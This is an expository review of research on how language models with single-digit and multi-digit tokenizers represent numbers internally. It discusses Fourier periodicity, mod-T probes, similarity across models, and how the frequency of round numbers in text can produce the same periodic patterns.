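# Number representations in language models with different tokenizers

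## How language models split numbers, and what the comparison can test

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. The network turns every number in its input, whether 7, 347 or 1945, into a vector, a long list of values that is the model's representation of the number. Researchers have found that parts of this vector rise and fall as the number increases, repeating every 2, 5 or 10 integers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reported the same periods in networks of quite different design. They named this agreement after convergent evolution in biology, the process by which vertebrates and cephalopods evolved eyes independently under similar pressures.

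Some language models split numbers differently from others. Meta's Llama 3 receives 347 as one unit, while Google's Gemma 2 receives it as three units, 3, 4 and 7. If two such models still learn to arrange numbers similarly, that is some reason to think that learning converges on a shared structure. If they do not, the structure may be a by-product of how their tokenizers split text.

### Tokens

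Language models process text as tokens, and the program that splits text into tokens is called a tokenizer. Most tokenizers use byte pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary from a sample of text. BPE starts with single characters, finds the pair of adjacent tokens that occurs most often, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. As a result, frequent words become single tokens and rare words are split into several.

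BPE splits numbers haphazardly. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that 710 may get its own token while 711 does not, depending on which strings happened to be common. Many developers therefore add a rule that separates digits before BPE begins, since a token can never cross such a cut. Llama 2 cuts after every digit. Llama 3 allows groups of up to three, as Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions* describes. Such a rule only limits how many consecutive digits a token can contain. *TokEval* (2026), a suite for evaluating tokenizers, includes a tokenizer trained with UnigramLM instead of BPE, under a rule that permitted three-digit groups, and that tokenizer's vocabulary still contained no entry with two or more digits in a row.

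A multi-digit tokenizer encodes many two- and three-digit whole numbers as one token each, while a single-digit tokenizer splits every number into separate digits.

### Inside the model

Nearly all the models that matter here are transformers. A transformer first looks up a stored vector for each token, the embedding, before any layer has processed it. From then on each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write this as

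$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + m_i^l,$$

where $h_i^l$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the outputs of the layer's two parts. The first part, attention, copies information from earlier positions to the current one, and nothing else in the network moves information between positions. The second is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position by itself. It consists of many neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed direction to the stream in proportion to the result.

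The model turns the final vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. It is trained by next-token prediction. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. To write a longer answer, the model appends its chosen token to the input and runs again.

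Llama 3 has an embedding for 347, which researchers can study without running the model. Gemma 2 has no embedding for 347, only one for each of the ten digits, and the embedding for 7 is the same in 7, 47 and 347. Any representation of 347 as a whole in Gemma 2 has to form in later layers, normally at the position of the last digit, after attention has brought over information about the 3 and the 4.

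### Probes, patching and Fourier spectra

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's vectors. The most useful kind here is the mod-T probe, which reads a number's remainder after division by T. A mod-10 probe recovers the last digit, and a mod-2 probe tells odd from even. Because guessing is right half the time in one case and a tenth of the time in the other, Fu and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy:

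$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

A kappa of zero means chance accuracy and 100% means perfect accuracy, whatever T is. An accuracy of 55% gives a kappa of 50% for a mod-10 probe but only 10% for a mod-2 probe.

When a probe succeeds, it shows that the information is present in a form the probe can read, but not that the model uses it. Failure is even weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot pick up, as Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) note of their own probes in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*.

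Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a vector. Suppose the model answers 34+21 correctly. The experimenter stores the vector at the position of 34, then runs the model on a second prompt, 52+21, and replaces the vector at 52 with the stored one. If the logit for 55 goes up, the stored vector carried information the model uses to compute the sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark averaged this effect over 100 pairs of prompts. In a variant, the experimenter substitutes a mathematical approximation of the stored vector to test whether it preserves that information. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods.

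Fourier analysis is the tool for finding the periods. Fu and colleagues apply it to the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to N − 1. In real-valued form, one takes the embeddings $e(n)$ in counting order, multiplies them by a cosine wave and by a sine wave of period T, and adds up the products:

$$A_T = \sum_n \cos\left(\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right) e(n), \qquad B_T = \sum_n \sin\left(\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right) e(n).$$

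The power at period T (frequency 1/T) is $(\|A_T\|^2 + \|B_T\|^2)/N$. It measures how much of the variation repeats every T integers. The powers at all frequencies form the spectrum. If one coordinate were +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones, the spectrum would peak at frequency 1/2 (period 2). A peak at frequency 1/T that stands out from its neighbours is a Fourier spike at period T.

A periodic component can be pictured as a circle. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes building number embeddings by hand, placing each number on one circle per digit. The number 347 is seven tenths of the way round the circle of period 10, at the same point as 7 and 17, and 47 hundredths of the way round the circle of period 100. A number's position on a circle gives its exact remainder when divided by the period. Several circles are needed because neighbours such as 347 and 348 are almost at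 the same point on a very large circle.

### How each model splits numbers

The table shows how the most-studied models, and a few related ones, split numbers. For GPT-J (an open model from 2021) and Pythia (a family of open research models), the range is the unbroken run of single-token numbers starting at zero. Above that range, only some numbers have their own token.

| Model | Whole numbers with their own token | 347 becomes | Source |
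|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 0–361, with a leading space | 347 | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0–557 | 347 | Kantamneni and Tegmark |
| Llama 3 | 0–999 | 347 | Fu and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | multi-digit numbers, including 347 | 347 | Baeumel and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0–999 | 347 | Fu and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | all strings of one to three digits | 347 | Singh and Strouse |
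| Llama 1, Llama 2 | 0–9 | 3 · 4 · 7 | Singh and Strouse |
| Mistral 7B | 0–9 | 3 · 4 · 7 | Singh and Strouse |
| Gemma 2 | 0–9 | 3 · 4 · 7 | Baeumel and colleagues |
| Qwen 2 | 0–9 | 3 · 4 · 7 | Baeumel and colleagues |

A statement about how "Llama" represents numbers is therefore incomplete without the version, because Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits and Llama 3 uses multi-digit tokens. DeepSeek changed in the same direction. Hugging Face lists DeepSeek-V2 as single-digit, whereas Fu and colleagues count a thousand single-token numbers in DeepSeek-V3.

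Models in the multi-digit group also differ from one another. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) puts Pythia, GPT-4o and Llama 3 in one class, which it treats as roughly base 1000, and compares it with a base 10 class. This is accurate for Llama 3 but simplifies Pythia, whose unbroken range of single-token numbers stops at 557. The older GPT-2 has tokens for 819 of the thousand numbers below 1000, by Fu and colleagues' count. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Mistral 7B (version 0.3) puts a separate space token before a number in running text, so 9 takes two tokens and 10 takes three. An experimenter comparing models therefore has to locate the last digit in each one instead of just counting positions.

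Among newer releases, Qwen still splits numbers into single digits. *Chapter 2 · Tokenization*, a tutorial with output from Qwen3.5's tokenizer, shows 1,000,000 broken into separate digits and commas. Fu and colleagues computed a number spectrum for Llama 4. A spectrum over hundreds of integers needs hundreds of number tokens, which suggests a multi-digit tokenizer, though they list no range for it. Gemma 4's tokenizer builds on SentencePiece, a widely used tokenizer library, according to Keras' *Gemma4Tokenizer* documentation. Llama 2 used SentencePiece too, but its digit splitting was an extra setting, so the library alone doesn't show how Gemma 4 splits 347.

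### Numbers of four or more digits

A single-digit tokenizer splits every number into individual digits, regardless of length. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into chunks of up to three digits, starting from the left, so 12345 becomes 123 · 45 and 31415926535 becomes 314 · 159 · 265 · 35. Commas, as in 12,345, group digits from the right, so the last group always holds the hundreds, tens and ones, and the group before it holds the thousands.

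The difference shows up in a sum that Hugging Face uses, 3789 + 8791 = 12580. Cutting from the left splits the numbers into 378 · 9 and 879 · 1, and the answer into 125 · 80. The tokens 378 and 879 both count tens, and they add up to 1257 tens, or 1258 with the carry from 9 + 1. But the first token of the answer, 125, counts hundreds, and the 8 is in the next token. Cutting from the right splits the numbers into 3 · 789 and 8 · 791, and the answer into 12 · 580. Here 789 + 791 gives 580 and a carry, and 3 + 8 plus the carry gives 12, so each answer token depends only on the two tokens in the same position and at most a carry.

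Misalignment of this kind measurably lowers accuracy. Singh and Strouse gave the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sums of numbers with seven to nine digits, once written plainly and once with commas, which force the tokenizer to group digits from the right. With commas, accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as a hash sign, did about as well, so familiarity with the comma is unlikely to explain the improvement. In a larger set of problems for GPT-3.5, accuracy with grouping from the left fell to 8.25% when the answer was longer than both addends. The wrong answers of the right length always had an error in the fourth digit, which is the first digit of the second token. These are old models, and the gap was already narrower in GPT-4. However, Hugging Face found a similar effect in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, where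 regrouping from the right, with no retraining, raised average accuracy on additions from 0.699 to 0.791.

Splitting a number into several tokens also complicates the study of representations. The token 378 has the same embedding in 378 as in 3789 (split into 378 and 9), but its 8 is in the ones place in the first number and the tens place in the second. A component of period 10 in that embedding encodes the 8, but only the later layers can determine its place value. Much of the detailed work avoids this problem by using only numbers that fit in one token.

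### One sum in two models

Numbers below 1000 are never misaligned, and they show the contrast between the tokenizers most clearly. Baeumel and colleagues use the sum 347 + 231 = 578.

| | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 347 · + · 231 · = | 3 · 4 · 7 · + · 2 · 3 · 1 · = |
| Output of the first step | 578 | 5 |
| Output of later steps | none | 7, then 8 |

Llama 3 must compute the hundreds, tens and units digits of 578 in a single pass through its layers. Gemma 2 outputs the 5 first and can compute the 7 and the 8 in later passes, which take its earlier digits as input. Random guessing among number tokens would be right one time in a thousand at Llama 3's only step and one time in ten at each of Gemma 2's three, so the chance of guessing the whole answer is the same. But the training signal differs. If Llama 3 produces 579 in training, the whole token is wrong and the penalty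 doesn't show that the error is in the units digit, whereas Gemma 2 receives a separate correction for each digit. Baeumel and colleagues call this aspect of a tokenizer output supervision.

Gemma 2's first step can be harder than this sum suggests. In 347 + 253 = 600, the units produce a carry, which makes the tens produce another, so the first digit is 6 instead of 5. To write that digit correctly, the model must take account of all six input digits. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes the underlying mismatch between models, which write from left to right, and the ordinary method of addition, which runs from right to left. A single-digit model may therefore need information about the later digits of an answer when it writes the first.

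The left-hand column does not hold for every multi-digit model either. The answer, 578, is above the range in which GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B encode every integer as a single token. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore used only addends from 0 to 99, so that no answer exceeds 198 and all three of their models can produce it in one token.

### The logic of the test

If models converge on a shared way of representing numbers, the same method should find the same structure on both sides of the table. Fu and colleagues distinguish two levels of agreement. Spectral convergence means that different models show Fourier spikes at the same periods. Geometric convergence, the more demanding level, means that the models arrange numbers so that a linear probe can recover their values mod T. One can add a third, causal level, which spectra and probes don't test: patching the same fitted shape into either model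 should change its answers in the same way.

If the structure is an artifact of the tokenizer, it should vary with how the tokenizer splits numbers. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 would share it, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B would lack it or have a different one, and Llama 2 would resemble Gemma 2 more than Llama 3.

An artifact of the data is harder to detect. People write numbers in base 10, favour round ones, and use some far more often than others, and every model in the table learned from such text. A pattern that came directly from those habits would appear whatever the tokenizer. Agreement between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 would therefore be evidence against the tokenizer explanation but not against the data explanation. Separating the data explanation from the idea that models converge because the structure is useful for handling numbers requires changing the text or the task.

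The way numbers are written can itself affect how language models represent them. Cacioli measured distances between the internal vectors of nearby numbers in six models, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B. In all six, the distances fitted better once he added a fixed jump wherever a number gains a digit, at 10 and at 100. A change in token count cannot fully explain this. The count rises at those points in Gemma 2 and Mistral 7B, but Llama 3 showed the jump too, and it encodes 9, 10, 99 and 100 as one token each. In Llama 3, adding the jump raised the rank correlation by 0.023 at 10 and by 0.319 at 100. The jump therefore appears with both kinds of tokenizer, and may reflect the written form of numbers more than their quantity.

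The choice of T also matters, because the last digit of a number fixes its remainder after division by 2, 5 and 10. In a single-digit model, a probe at the last digit of 347 can get all three remainders from the token 7 alone, even if the model has done nothing with the 3 and the 4. Its success is therefore very little evidence that the model represents 347. A probe for the hundreds digit, or for the remainder after division by 3 or 7, cannot succeed reliably unless information from the earlier digits has reached that position. Llama 3 differs because 347 is a single token and its embedding is not built from the digits, so the model had to learn whatever a probe finds in it.

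Finally, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 differ in much more than their tokenizers. Meta and Google trained them on different text, with different architectures and at different sizes, and Baeumel and colleagues accept that architecture, data, optimizer and scale all shape what a model learns. If the models agree despite these differences, none of the things that differ can be necessary for the shared structure, and the more the models differ, the more informative their agreement is. If they disagree, the cause could be the tokenizer or any of the other differences.

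Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning from the main computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. Eleven stated how the models they tested split numbers, and 83 compared models that use single-digit tokens with models that use multi-digit tokens without mentioning the difference. The direct way to isolate the tokenizer's effect is to train models that are identical except for the tokenizer, but so far this has been done only with small models. A finished production model uses one tokenizer for both input and output, and nobody can replace it while keeping everything the model has learned the same.

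## Similarity of number embeddings across models

The easiest way to compare models is to examine the vectors inside them after training. For example, a researcher can put Llama 3's embeddings of 0 to 999 in numerical order, look for repeating patterns, and do the same with another model. These comparisons provide evidence about spectral and geometric convergence, but not about causal convergence.

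### Why periods of 2, 5 and 10

Fu and colleagues use the discrete Fourier transform in its complex form:

$$F_\nu = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} e(n)\,\exp(-2\pi i \nu n), \qquad \nu = \frac{k}{N},\quad k = 0, \dots, N-1.$$

Here N is the number of numbers that have an embedding, and ν is a frequency in cycles per integer. The squared length of $F_\nu$ equals the power computed from the separate cosine and sine sums. Frequencies ν and 1 − ν always have equal power, so there are 500 distinct frequencies above zero when N is 1000.

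A short calculation shows what base 10 should do to this spectrum. Suppose one part of the embedding depends only on the last digit, so that every number ending in r contains the same vector f(r). Writing n as 10m + r, the contribution of that part is proportional to

$$\sum_{r=0}^{9} f(r)\,\exp(-2\pi i \nu r)\;\sum_{m=0}^{99} \exp(-2\pi i \nu \cdot 10m).$$

The second sum equals 100 when 10ν is a whole number, and otherwise its terms cancel to zero. Apart from a constant, the last digit can therefore have power only at frequencies 1/10, 2/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 5/10, which correspond to periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. The tens digit repeats every 100 integers, so its power falls on multiples of 1/100.

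The calculation holds for any arrangement of the ten vectors f(0) to f(9). The spikes will appear at the same places whether the vectors lie on a circle or point in ten unrelated directions.

Fu and colleagues also tried other bases, training models from scratch on six-digit addition. Probes on the embeddings perfectly recovered remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and mod 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16 the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and every probe stayed at chance, even though the last digit of a base-16 numeral fixes the remainders after division by 2, 4, 8 and 16. So a model may not use the periods its base makes available. Fu and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that 10 and 15 are products of two numbers with no common factor, so adding last digits splits into two smaller independent problems, while 16 cannot be split this way.

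Models trained on ordinary text show the expected periods. In 2024, Zhou, Fu, Sharan and Jia reported spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in a study of how pretrained transformers add. Fu and colleagues then found them in every pretrained system they examined. These included the transformers GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and several language models built on other designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, which carry a running state through the text. They also included GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a single vector based on the words around it. However, the spikes also appear without any model, in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text.

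### Comparing whole arrangements

Two models can share a spectrum and still arrange their numbers differently. Embeddings from different models have different lengths and no common axes, so they cannot be compared coordinate by coordinate. *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) therefore used representational similarity analysis, which compares the relations between numbers in one model with those in another. If 347 is closer to 357 than to 362 in Llama 3, for example, the analysis tests whether the same is true in Microsoft's Phi 4.

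The procedure has two steps. For model A one computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way, for every pair of numbers, and collects the results in a list:

$$s_A = \big(\cos(a_1, a_2),\; \cos(a_1, a_3),\; \dots,\; \cos(a_{n-1}, a_n)\big).$$

Štefánik and colleagues compared number embeddings in eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. For each model, they listed the similarity between embeddings for every pair among 1,000 numbers, or 499,500 pairs. They then compared the lists for every two models using Spearman correlation, which depends only on how each list ranks its pairs. As a baseline, they did the same with 1,000 random word pieces found in all the models' vocabularies. For every two models, the correlation was higher for numbers than for word pieces. The correlations for numbers were high both within and between families, though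 some models, especially the Phi ones, matched the others less well.

Random word pieces are a fairly weak baseline because they have no order, while any two models that place 8 near 9 and 300 near 400 will have somewhat similar number embeddings. The scores show that the arrangements are alike, but some of the similarity could arise because both models place numbers of similar size close together.

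Štefánik and colleagues' second measure compares the periodic part of the embeddings. They reduced each model's embeddings with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most, and applied a Fourier transform. They took each model's 63 strongest frequencies and, for each pair of models, divided the number of frequencies in both lists by the number in either list. The result was 1, meaning perfect agreement, for every pair. Random word pieces showed no similar agreement.

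Two random selections of 63 from 500 frequencies would share only about eight, so agreement on all 63 is very unlikely to be chance. But the measure ignores the order and strength of the frequencies. It also depends on the length of the lists, since any two lists would match if they included all 500 frequencies. A pattern in the last two digits can occupy at most 50 frequencies, which leaves 13 of the 63 for slow changes with magnitude. Perfect overlap is therefore roughly what one would expect if all the models' embeddings encoded the last two digits and approximate size.

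### Reading a number from its embedding

The third line of evidence comes from a probe that an overlapping group of researchers designed earlier. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, wanted to recover the exact number from its embedding. An ordinary classifier won't do, because each model has only one embedding for 42. If 42 is in the training set, the classifier can memorize it, and if 42 isn't there, the classifier has no class to put it in. Their probe describes every number in advance by a fixed set of waves:

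$$f_{\sin}(x) = (W_{\text{out}} S)^{\top} (W_{\text{in}}\, x).$$

The matrix S has a column for each number i, containing sines and cosines of i at many frequencies. The probe learns a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ that compresses the embedding x to 100 values and a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ that maps each column of S to the same 100-dimensional space. The dot product of the compressed embedding with each mapped column gives a score for each number, and the probe predicts the number with the highest score. Because S also has columns for numbers left out of the training set, the probe can identify those numbers too, provided the model's embeddings follow the same sinusoidal pattern for all numbers.

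Kadlčík and colleagues trained the probe on 95% of the numbers and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times so that every number was tested. In each test, the probe had to choose among all the numbers. They compared this sinusoidal probe with three alternatives: a linear fit to the number's value, an exponential version of that fit, and a probe of the same form that used binary digits instead of waves. The sinusoidal probe consistently did best and was nearly perfect on most of the models, which came from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 series and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on real embeddings in shuffled order, so the probe could not have produced these results by itself.

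The sinusoidal probe's success over the linear one is good evidence that the embeddings encode more than magnitude. It is weaker evidence that they represent numbers on circles, because a pattern in the last digit repeats every ten numbers and can also be written as a sum of waves. None of the four probes used decimal digits, the obvious alternative description. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) favours that description.

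Unlike those of the other models, the embeddings of OLMo 2 32B show little wave-like regularity, and the sinusoidal probe did poorly on them. Smaller OLMo 2 models with the same kind of number tokens do show the pattern, so multi-digit tokens do not always produce it. Its absence does not seem to hurt OLMo 2 32B's arithmetic. The model's error rate was 0.05% on additions of numbers below 500 and 0.37% on subtractions of numbers below 1000, compared with 0.24% and 0.01% for Llama 3 8B, which has the regular pattern. A model can evidently add well without regular waves in its embeddings, though they might still form in later layers.

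Within a model, departures from the pattern may affect arithmetic. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Of these, only the number 4 could occur as an input in the addition test. About 0.4% of the possible pairs contain it, yet 4.6% of the model's wrong additions involved a misread number. Subtraction shows no such excess, with misread numbers in 0.39% of the errors and roughly 0.6% of the possible pairs. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the four embeddings until the probe read them correctly, the error rate on calculations involving those numbers fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication. They acknowledge that this is a small experiment on four tokens.

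### Later layers and longer numbers

An embedding is only the model's starting point, so Štefánik and colleagues trained the sinusoidal probe on the residual stream after each layer. They first used additions, where the probe had to recover the second addend, and then ordinary text from mathematical word problems, dates in legal documents, medical diagnosis codes and recipes. Common numbers would have dominated this text, so they replaced the original numbers with random ones to give every number an equal chance of appearing. They held out 100 numbers for testing.

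Across six models, probe accuracy was above 90% in most cases and above 70% in all but three. Most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. Probes trained on text also worked on arithmetic prompts, while those trained only on arithmetic were less accurate on text.

Number representations mostly keep the same form through the middle layers of a network. Some persistence is expected because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but the form could still have changed at every step. Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on all layers but one and tested it on the layer left out. It scored 95 to 100% on the intermediate layers of three models, but the first and last layers were exceptions. In Llama 3.2 1B, the intermediate layers used a small number of waves, while the input and output ends spread the information over many more. The attention output in that model largely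 disrupted the wave pattern, the MLP restored much of it, and the residual stream carried it from layer to layer.

Štefánik and colleagues used the same probes to follow calculations through the layers of Llama 3.2 3B. Among problems that the model eventually got wrong, they found the correct answer in intermediate layers for 94.4% of divisions, 56.8% of subtractions and 26.3% of multiplications. Deleting any one of the three layers that most often turned a correct division result into a wrong one reduced division errors by 27 to 64%. They caution that lower layers contain very few correct answers, which limits the method. The deletion experiment also provides little evidence about the waves themselves, because deleting a layer removes everything it computes.

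These models must combine several tokens to represent longer numbers, as Gemma 2 must for every number above 9. Štefánik and colleagues put numbers of two to six tokens into BBC news text and probed Llama 3.2 1B at the last token of each number. The probe recovered the preceding token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, and was close to zero for the fifth token back. Some of this ability extends beyond numbers, since a different method that translates intermediate vectors into predictions about words could also recover earlier words from later positions, though less accurately.

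The probe recovers pieces of a number, such as 123 and 45, but a vector that encodes both pieces does not necessarily represent 12,345. To show that the model has combined the pieces into one quantity, a probe would have to recover something that depends on all of them together.

Štefánik and colleagues later published this work as *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. "Universal" here means across models from three developers, most layers, and several kinds of text. Mod-T probes show in more detail what the models have in common.

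### Remainders in eight pretrained models

Fu and colleagues trained linear mod-T probes on the embeddings of eight pretrained models, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). The table gives Cohen's kappa in percent for seven of the nine values of T they tried. N is the number of single-token numbers in each model.

| Model | N | mod 2 | mod 5 | mod 10 | mod 4 | mod 3 | mod 9 | mod 7 |
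|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 819 | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | −3.5 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 819 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | −10.4 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1000 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 34.3 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 877 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 99.4 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1000 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 73.7 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 999 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 48.5 | 3.3 | −8.1 |
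| Llama 3 8B | 1000 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 99.8 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1000 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

In the first three columns (mod 2, 5 and 10), every model scores at least 98.4, whatever its size or design. The last digit determines these remainders. Mod 4 depends on the last two digits, and its scores range from 64.5 to 98.8.

The models differ widely on mod 3, where GPT-2 XL has a kappa of −10.4 and Llama 3 8B has 99.8. Within the Llama 3 series, kappa rises with model size, from 34.3 to 73.7 to 99.8. Size predicts kappa poorly elsewhere, since Mamba 2.8B reaches 99.4 and the larger Falcon-Mamba 7B only 48.5. Only DeepSeek-V3 does well on mod 7 and mod 9.

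A remainder after division by 3 depends on every digit. For example, 347 leaves 2 because its digits add up to 14, which also leaves 2. If an embedding were just the sum of a hundreds vector, a tens vector and a units vector, a linear probe could only add up one score per digit for each possible remainder, and no choice of scores gives the right remainder for every number. Llama 3 8B, Mamba 2.8B and DeepSeek-V3, which score high, must therefore have learned something about numbers beyond a separate code for each digit. The other five models have learned it partially or not at all, at least in a form that a linear probe can use.

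The negative scores are surprising because guessing should give zero. A kappa of −10.4 for mod 3 means that the probe was right 26% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The likely cause is that similar numbers have similar embeddings. Raising any one digit of a number by 1 changes its remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, so a probe that predicts an unseen number's remainder from the numbers with the most similar embeddings will tend to be wrong. The same tendency helps for mod 10, because 337 and 357 have the same remainder as 347.

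Fu and colleagues repeated the test with numbers up to 999,999, which take two or three tokens, on all the models in the table except DeepSeek-V3. They probed the middle layer at the last token. Kappa was at least 97.7 for mod 2, 5 and 10, at least 96.3 for mod 100, and between 88.4 and 99.0 for mod 1000. For mod 7 it was between −1.8 and 2.7, which is chance level.

They describe this as a harder test because the last token does not determine the whole number, so the model has to carry information forward from earlier tokens. That is true of mod 7, but much less so of the other columns. Llama 3 splits 123456 into 123 and 456, and the second token gives the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1000. Mod 1000 requires the first token only for four- and five-digit numbers. About nine in ten numbers in the whole range have six digits, so if the test samples the range evenly, a Llama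 model that carried nothing forward could still get about 90% of the mod-1000 remainders right. The three Llama models scored 88.4, 92.1 and 92.1.

GPT-2 offers better evidence. It has no token for some three-digit strings, so its last token more often holds too few digits to determine the remainder mod 1000. Its kappa of 98.1 for mod 1000 therefore suggests that earlier digits reach the last position. Fu and colleagues also report some success with mod 10,000, which requires a fourth digit. Together with Štefánik and colleagues' recovery of earlier tokens, these results indicate that the pieces of a long number are available at its last token, but no linear probe has found a remainder there that depends on all of them.

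### The limits of "universal"

The similarity study and the probe study both include only models with a separate token for every number from 0 to 999. Kadlčík and colleagues chose their models for this property, and Štefánik and colleagues used the same three families. The agreement among these models is therefore not evidence against the view that the structure is an artifact of the tokenizer. They all encode 347 as a single token, so if that view is correct, they should all represent it alike.

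Fu and colleagues' eight models vary more. GPT-2 and Mamba 2.8B lack tokens for some of the first thousand numbers. Mamba uses the same tokenizer as Pythia (Gu and Dao, 2023, *Mamba*) and has no attention layers. Singh and Strouse found no clear pattern in such gaps for GPT-3, although nearly all multiples of 10 had a token. So the near-perfect scores for mod 2, 5 and 10 do not require a transformer or a complete and orderly set of number tokens. However, all of these scores come from models with multi-digit tokenizers, and only from numbers that are single tokens.

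An embedding study can go no further than this, because Gemma 2 has only ten digit embeddings, which would give a mod-10 probe one example of each remainder and none left for testing. In Gemma 2's later layers, a probe could still get the remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 from the last digit alone, and these are the only remainders on which all eight models agree. The multi-digit models differ on the remainders that would test whether Gemma 2 has combined digits into a number, such as those mod 3 and mod 7, so there is no common pattern to compare Gemma 2 with. The tens and hundreds digits are more promising, because the multi-digit models appear to encode them reliably.

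Only one similarity analysis has covered models with both kinds of tokenizer, and it measured ordering by size rather than periodicity. Cacioli, who also found a jump in distance where numbers gain a digit, compared each model's internal vectors with a theoretical scale on which the distance between two numbers depends on the difference between their logarithms. For the numbers from 4 to 20, the correlation with this scale at the best layer was 0.92 for Llama 3 8B, 0.89 for Mistral 7B and 0.83 for Gemma 2 9B. Models with both kinds of tokenizer therefore roughly order these numbers by size, with 4 and 5 further apart than 19 and 20. The fit was much poorer between 70 and 130, with correlations of 0.44, 0.14 and 0.26 respectively. Cacioli did not compare the models with one another or look for periods, and the numbers from 4 to 20 cover less than two cycles of ten.

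## Periodic patterns explained by number frequencies in text

Fu and colleagues arranged the raw counts of number tokens in numerical order and applied the same Fourier transform they had used on embeddings. The resulting spectrum had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. A network could therefore develop such peaks in its embeddings just by learning which numbers are common, without learning anything about last digits or remainders.

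### Why the counts are periodic

People use round numbers far more often than the numbers next to them. *Large-scale patterns of number use in spoken and written English* (Woodin, Winter and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 1.7 million numbers in the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of late twentieth-century speech and writing. The number 100 occurs 14,819 times, 99 occurs 881 times and 101 occurs 429 times. The contrast is sharper around 1000, which occurs 6,975 times, while 999 occurs 182 times and 1001 occurs 54 times.

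Round numbers are more frequent in text partly because people use them as approximations. A speaker can say 100 when the true figure is 103, but would hardly do the reverse. Manufacturers also sell things in packs of ten, and people celebrate a fiftieth anniversary more than a fifty-first. *On Round Numbers* (Jansen and Pollmann, 2001) found that a number's frequency depends on its magnitude and roundness in Dutch, English, German and French, so mixing these languages in the training text would not remove the pattern.

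Woodin and colleagues also estimated how different kinds of roundness affect a number's frequency when magnitude is held constant, using all the whole numbers from 1 to a million. Being a multiple of 10 raised a number's expected frequency about twelvefold. Being a multiple of 5 had almost no effect by itself, though other kinds of roundness considerably raised the expected frequency of numbers such as 25, 50 and 250. Most numbers in that range are well above 1000, so these estimates may not hold for small numbers.

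A preference for multiples of 10 is enough to produce all the spikes. Suppose every multiple of 10 below 1000 occurs a fixed number of extra times. This surplus depends only on the last digit, so its power falls on the periods already derived for last digits: 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. The power is equal at all five because only numbers ending in 0 have the surplus. The spike at period 2 appears because all multiples of 10 are even, so it doesn't require a general preference for even numbers. A further fixed surplus for every multiple of 5 would add power only at periods 5 and 2½.

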